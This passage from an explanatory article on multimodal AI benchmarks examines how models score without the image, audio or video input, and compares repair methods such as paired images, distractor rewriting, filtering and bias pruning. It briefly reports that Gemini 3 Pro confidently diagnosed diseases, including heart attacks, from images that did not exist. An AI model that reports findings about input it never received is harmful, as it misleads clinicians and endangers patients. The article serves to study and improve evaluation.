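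Without the images, models scored about 25% on RadImageNet-VQA's multiple-choice questions, the same as guessing, and 2 to 10% on its open-ended ones. The correct answers came largely from cautious defaults, with some models choosing "no pathology seen", which is correct for the normal scans. On two older radiology benchmarks, VQA-RAD and SLAKE, the models scored 11.5 to 33% without images.

Butsanets and colleagues conclude that the benchmark has no linguistic shortcuts, but constant answers do better than their text-only results suggest. Always answering "abdomen" to the open-ended questions about body parts should score 31.3%, because the abdomen appears in that share of the images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored only 37.5% with the images. Always answering "no pathology seen" to the multiple-choice disease questions should score 28.1%, the share of scans that are normal. LLaVA-Med scored 26.4%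 with the images.

A text-only model trained on the benchmark's millions of training questions could learn these frequencies and perhaps others. But the results without such training show that today's models do poorly on RadImageNet-VQA when they rely only on general medical knowledge, unlike on the exam questions above.

### What an inflated score means for clinical readiness

Gu and colleagues warn that scores on medical benchmarks don't directly reflect readiness for real-world use. A model that reaches the right diagnosis from a patient's age, symptoms and test results has a useful skill, but its score doesn't show that it can read scans. The writer of an exam case usually knows the diagnosis and chooses details to fit it. In practice, a doctor often orders a scan because the history leaves the diagnosis open, and the scan may contradict what the history suggests.

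A finding can also be much rarer among a hospital's patients than in a balanced benchmark. On Lotfinia and colleagues' balanced set, the four systems that use the image reported a finding in 40 to 49% of the X-rays that didn't show it. Suppose a system detects 90% of true cases and raises a false alarm on 45% of the other X-rays. Its accuracy on a balanced test would be 72.5%, close to that of the best system in the study. If only 50 of a hospital's 1,000 X-rays showed the finding, the system would report it correctly in 45 and incorrectly in about 428, so fewer than one in ten of its positive reports would be right. Its accuracy would be about 57%, while always answering "no" would score 95%.

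A model that can answer without an image is also dangerous when an image goes missing. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of nonexistent medical images, 200 times each, with a prompt that falsely listed one attachment. Diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal results and refusals combined, and included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If an electrocardiogram failed to upload, a hospital system built on such a model could report a heart attack without warning that the recording was missing.

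## Repairing a benchmark that fails the check

When a text-only model scores far above chance on a benchmark, the designers can change the questions or delete some of them. A small edit may be enough to fix a single item. For example, replacing "moo sound" with "animal sound" would repair MMAU's moo item. A benchmark with thousands of items needs a more systematic method. Researchers have added a second image to each question, rewritten the wrong options, removed questions that models can answer without the input, and pruned questions in rounds according to a bias score.

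### A second image for each question

Goyal and colleagues built VQA v2 by pairing questions with two similar images that lead to different answers. For example, "What sport is this?" might appear once with a picture of tennis and again with a picture of baseball. A text-only model gives the same answer both times, so it can't score above 50% on a complete set of such pairs.

A ceiling of 50% is still high for open-ended questions. Designers can lower it by giving a point only when a model gets both halves of a pair right, as *TimeBlind* does with its instance accuracy. A text-only model that always gives the same answer to the same question then scores zero.

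Some questions can't be paired because no recording would change their answer. A sheep is never the source of a "moo sound", for example, so that question has to be reworded. Pairing also takes a lot of work, because someone has to find the second image and collect new answers. It protects only against text shortcuts, so to stop a model from answering without reading the question, designers have to pair two questions with one image, as POPE does.

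### Rewriting the wrong options

Many of MuChoMusic's distractors are easy to rule out. One question asks which instrument begins a piece, and the options are "Synthesizer", "Rueful tune", "Acoustic guitar" and "Vocals". Without access to the audio, Llama 3.1 70B rejected "Rueful tune" because it isn't an instrument and correctly chose "Acoustic guitar" because many songs open with one.

Zang and colleagues kept MuChoMusic's recordings, questions and correct answers and replaced only the distractors, using a method they call RUListening. It relies on a measure called the perceptual index:

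PI = p(D | q) / p(Y | q)

Here q is the question, D is the set of distractors, Y is the set of all the options, and p is the probability that a text-only model assigns to each option. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and each of three distractors 0.2, the index is 0.6. A model with no preference among four options has an index of 0.75. An index above 0.75 means that the text makes the model favor a wrong answer.

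The method has four steps:

1. DeepSeek-V3 reads the question, a description of the recording and the correct answer, and writes a large pool of plausible wrong answers in the same style.
2. Qwen 2.5 7B, which gets only text, rates the correct answer against three of these at a time. The wrong answer with the highest probability stays in the pool.
3. The second step repeats until four distractors are left.
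4. Each question appears in the new test four times, each time with a different three of the four distractors.

The average index rose from 0.427 to 0.861, meaning that the average probability Qwen assigned to the correct answers fell from 57% to 14%. The 11 text-only models, the best of which had scored 56.4% on the original, fell to near chance. The audio models also fell to about chance or below when noise replaced the music. OpenMU, which had scored lower than its own backbone on the original test, now scored higher.

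One small model selected all the distractors, but they also worked on the other models. Across questions, the index correlated with accuracy at −0.74 for the text-only models and −0.33 for the audio models.

However, an average of 14% is well below the 25% expected from random guessing, so the correct answer now tends to be one to which a language model assigns a low probability. If a language model's top-ranked option is correct only 10% of the time, a system that avoids that option and guesses among the other three would score 30%. Training a text-only model on the rewritten test would show whether a model can learn to do this.

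New distractors also can't fix a bad question. Zang and colleagues found two questions whose correct answer is "Not specified in the description", and 17 that mention where a piece was recorded, which nobody can tell by listening. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 201 of the 1,187 question-answer pairs as problematic, although some of its objections were mistaken.

*MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl et al., 2025) had a similar problem with questions about microscope images. Biologists wrote long questions and answers, and a language model turned them into multiple-choice items. GPT-4o scored 93% on these items without the images. It could eliminate many distractors with general knowledge of biology, and others were vaguer than the correct answer. The researchers then built RefineBot, an agent that rewrites questions to remove such shortcuts. On the finished benchmark, the best model scored 53% with the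 images.

### Removing what models can answer without the input

Deleting questions is simpler than rewriting them, and a designer's main decision is how much evidence to require before deleting one. In *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave the questions of MMMU to four open-weight language models without the images, ten times each. They counted a model as able to answer a question if it was right more than five times, and dropped questions that at least three models could answer. They then drew 60 of the remaining questions in each of 30 subjects. Experts removed 70 of these 1,800 because they had no clear connection to their images.

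This filter removes very few questions by luck. A model that guesses independently each time among four options gets more than five out of ten right about 2% of the time, and three of four such models would almost never do so on the same question. Even if each model repeated one random guess all ten times, the filter would remove only about 5% of the questions. But it keeps many guessable questions. One that two models answer correctly every time stays in unless a third model gets it right more than five times.

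Yue and colleagues also raised the number of options from four to ten, and GPT-4o's score with the images fell from 64.7% to 54.0%. If the model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer, about 5.7 of those 10.7 points come from fewer lucky guesses and the rest from the new distractors.

The last step was to make a version in which each question appears inside a photograph or screenshot along with its picture. This tests whether a model can read and see at once, but it doesn't remove clues in the wording, because a model that can read the screenshot gets the same text. A text-only check of this version would have to cover the picture and leave the words visible.

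A stricter filter produced the test for DCASE's *Audio-Dependent Question Answering*, a 2026 task in a research challenge on sound recognition. People wrote most of the items for it, and a small portion came from MMAU, MMAR and MMSU. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Summary of DCASE 2026 Task 5*, describe four stages:

1. Several audio models answer each question with silence in place of the recording. The organizers discard the item if more than one of them is right.
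2. They calculate the perplexity of each option, a measure of how unexpected a language model finds a text, again with silence. They discard the item if the correct option has the lowest perplexity.
3. A text-only model reads the question and options. They discard the item if it answers correctly.
4. People check that the answer is right for the recording, and that each distractor is plausible but doesn't match the sound.

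The final test has 3,000 items with four options each. Fourteen teams entered 36 systems, all built on open models. The best scored 58.33% and the median was 50.87%.

He and colleagues give no scores with silent audio for this test. *Learning from Audio-Dependency Errors* (Nam, 2026), by a participant, reports them for the 1,607 development questions, which had passed the same four stages. Qwen3-Omni scored 65.90% with the recordings, 30.93% with empty audio and 29.25% with recordings from other items. After correction for chance, it kept about 14% of its score without the audio. The models that Foo and colleagues tested on MMAU kept 45%, so the filter seems to have worked well, though not perfectly.

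Nam labels 402 of the development questions "easy text-prior" because the model got them right both with and without the recording. But by guessing, the model would get about 409 of the 1,607 development questions right without the recording, and it would get roughly 270 of those right with the recording too. Luck could therefore explain about two thirds of the 402.

The second and third stages are the weak points of this filter, because each depends on a single answer. When the text of a four-option item contains no clue, the correct option still has the lowest perplexity a quarter of the time, and a text-only model still guesses correctly a quarter of the time, so the two stages together would discard 44% of good items. The filter also leaves only items whose lowest-perplexity option is wrong. A system that repeated the measurement with the same model and avoided that option could therefore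 score 33% by guessing among the other three.

All 36 systems missed the same 233 items. If they had guessed independently, the expected number of items missed by all of them would be less than one. He and colleagues attribute this to shared weaknesses in the underlying models. That is likely, but the filter may contribute, because it favors items whose text suggests a wrong answer. The reviewers may also have overlooked errors in the answer key for some of the 233.

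### Pruning in rounds

Brown and colleagues remove questions according to their bias scores, which come from a text-only model trained on the rest of the test. They call the procedure iterative bias pruning:

1. Calculate the bias score of every question still in the benchmark.
2. Stop if the highest score is below a chosen threshold, or if the number of removed questions has reached a set limit.
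3. Remove a small batch of questions, chosen mainly for their high scores.
4. Go back to the first step.

Recalculating the scores matters because each removal changes the patterns in the remaining questions. If "2" is the most common answer to counting questions, removing many questions with that answer may make "3" the most common. A designer who calculated the scores only once would miss this change and keep removing "2"s.

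Brown and colleagues applied the procedure to VSI-Bench, using the random forest to calculate the scores, and called the result VSI-Bench-Debiased. Their removal counts cover four categories, which contain 3,056 of the benchmark's 5,130 questions. They removed 937 of those 3,056, or 30.7%. The share removed was highest for counting questions (36.8%) and lowest for questions about order of appearance (26.2%). The table shows LLaVA-Video-7B's scores on both versions, in percent.

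| | With video | Without video | Modality gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VSI-Bench, before fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| VSI-Bench, after fine-tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Debiased, before fine-tuning | 31.3 | 20.3 | 11.0 |
| Debiased, after fine-tuning | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.6 |

The gap between the fine-tuned model's scores with and without the video widened from 12.4 to 16.6 points. This is fairly good evidence that the repair worked, because a random forest, not the fine-tuned model, selected the questions. But the repair is only partial, since the model still gets two thirds of its full score without the video, down from 78% on the original benchmark.

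The paper reports that always choosing the most frequent answer scores 34.0% on both versions. Pruning changed how often each answer is correct, so the figure for the debiased version was probably carried over from the original. Designers should recalculate the constant-answer baseline after every repair.

Brown and colleagues considered rewriting questions instead of removing them, but warn that this can introduce new biases that nobody has measured.

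### How much a filter removes by luck

Asadi and colleagues propose a much stricter rule, B-Clean, for comparing a particular set of models on an existing benchmark. Each model first answers every question once without the images. The evaluator then removes every question that at least one model got right and compares the models on the rest with the images included. When applied to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the rule removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks.

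Luck alone would remove a large part of the questions. If a question has k options, three independent random guessers all get it wrong with probability (1 − 1/k)³. The filter removes any question that at least one guesser gets right, so on average it would remove 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% of questions with five options and 1 − 0.75³ = 57.8% of those with four.

| Benchmark | Options | Questions before | Questions after | Removed | Three random guessers would remove |
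| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MicroVQA | 5 | 1,042 | 240 | 77.0% | 48.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 5 | 2,000 | 514 | 74.3% | 48.8% |
| MMMU-Pro | 4 | 1,730 | 428 | 75.3% | 57.8% |

The option counts are the ones Asadi and colleagues give for the versions they used. The count for MMMU-Pro in particular needs checking, because the benchmark's official score averages the ten-option and screenshot versions. Random choice scores 12.8% on the ten-option version, so removing every question that at least one of three random guessers answers correctly would remove about 34% of that version.

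Without the images, the models averaged 47.4% on MMMU-Pro, which is what they would score if they could answer about 30% of the questions and guessed on the rest. If all three could answer the same 30%, B-Clean would remove 70% of the benchmark, and more than half of the removed questions would be removed only because of lucky guesses. The share actually removed is a little higher, presumably because the models can't all answer the same questions.

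Adding more models makes the problem worse. Ten random guessers would remove 94% of a four-option test. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* applied the same rule with five models to a mixed collection of questions and flagged 61.0% of the multiple-choice ones. Five random guessers would have flagged 69.9%. The models flagged fewer questions partly because they often declined to answer or returned nothing.

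Repeating the text-only runs separates lucky guesses from tasks whose text gives away the answer. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of 522 visual reasoning tasks, GPT-6 Astra attempted every task three times without the images or videos. It succeeded at least once on 67 tasks but all three times on only 4. One of the tasks asks whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director. The model correctly said no, but a guess would be right about half the time. If a designer removed all 67 tasks, nearly all of those lost would be sound.

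### Why scores fall on a filtered benchmark

The models' scores with images changed as follows after B-Clean, in percent.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MicroVQA | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |

After filtering, GPT-5.1 scores below the 20% expected from random guessing on MicroVQA. The filter itself is partly responsible for this result, so we can't conclude from it that the model is unable to interpret microscope images at all, or that its original 61.5% came from the text.

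GPT-5.1 got every remaining question wrong without the image, so if it repeated its earlier answers, it would score zero rather than the 20% expected from chance. If it got nothing from the images, repeated its earlier answer half the time and guessed at random otherwise, it would score 10%. Its 15.4% could therefore include some questions that it answered using the image. On a filtered benchmark, a model that gets nothing from the images would score between zero and chance, depending on how often it repeats its earlier answers.

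The filter also discards evidence that a model uses images. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 of MicroVQA's questions correctly with the images and 456 without, so it got at least 185 right only with the image. Only 37 of the questions it answered correctly remain after filtering, so the filter removed at least 148 of the questions it needed the image for, because one of the Gemini models happened to get them right without it.

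B-Clean keeps most questions whose answer key is wrong, because a capable model seldom picks a wrong option that is marked as correct. If 5% of MicroVQA's 1,042 answers were wrong and all of those questions survived the filtering, they would make up more than a fifth of the remaining 240. The obvious safeguard is a human review after the filtering, like the last stage of the DCASE filter.

Asadi and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They say that the filtered scores aren't absolute measures, and they caution against comparing them with the scores of models outside the filtering set. An outside model that guessed at random would score 20% on the filtered MicroVQA, while a candidate that repeated its answers from the filtering run would score zero. However, they also describe the remaining questions as ones that "none of the candidate models could answer without visual input". Each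 model ran only once, at a temperature setting that makes answers vary, so the filtering shows only that none of them answered these questions correctly in that run.

They also note that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed places in the ranking on two of the three benchmarks, and take this as a sign that the original rankings were partly inflated. On MedXpertQA-MM, the two models were 0.4 points apart before the filtering and 2.0 points apart after it, so chance could easily explain the change. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 went from 8.0 points ahead to 1.1 points behind. The new order is uncertain, since 1.1 points is about five questions out of 428, but the loss of the lead is probably too large to be chance. That doesn't prove the lead came from the text, because the filter lowers a model's score more if the model tends to repeat its earlier answers.

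A designer can avoid most of these problems by filtering with models that won't be in the comparison. These models should answer the questions without the images several times, with the options in a different order each time, and the designer should remove only the questions they consistently get right. The models in the comparison should then answer the remaining questions again without the images. Those scores are the right baseline for their scores with images, because the filter didn't use those answers.

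### What the remaining questions no longer cover

Any filter changes what a benchmark tests. After B-Clean, MMMU-Pro has an average of 14 questions per subject, too few to measure how well a model does in any one subject. Yue and colleagues avoided this problem in their own filtering by drawing the same number of questions from each subject afterward.

Filters also remove ordinary cases. Pruning VSI-Bench tends to remove questions about dishwashers, whose sizes barely vary, and keep questions about ceiling lights, whose sizes vary more. This suits a test of measuring by eye, but the score no longer shows how often a model would be correct about the objects in a typical room, where knowing the usual size of a dishwasher helps. Anyone who needs that figure can keep the original test and report both scores.

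### Testing the repaired benchmark again

Filtering removes questions that the filtering models can answer from the text, but later models can still answer some of the rest. Yue and colleagues filtered their benchmark with four language models from 2024. On its four-option version, GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models score between 44% and 50% without the images, compared with 24.9% for random choice. Later models can also answer rewritten questions without the images. The same three models score between 32% and 45% this way on MicroVQA, whose questions RefineBot had rewritten to remove shortcuts.

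Newer models may know more, or they may have seen the questions. Both benchmarks are public, and Asadi and colleagues argue that public benchmarks inevitably end up in training data. They recommend tests that are private or change regularly. For a public benchmark, designers should repeat the text-only run with the strongest current models every time they update the leaderboard, and give each repaired version its own version number so that nobody mixes up the scores.

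New questions solve only the problem of memorization. *Music I Care About* (Sourada, Vendrame and Hajič, 2026) describes a program that writes a test from any collection of sheet music a user supplies. It fills in templates, such as a question about the pitch of the fourth soprano note, and works out the answers from the notation, so no model can have seen the test before. When the researchers withheld the music from two Gemini models or replaced it with noise, the scores dropped clearly but stayed above the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers suspect that the distractors are the cause, and suggest choosing them with Zang and colleagues' method.
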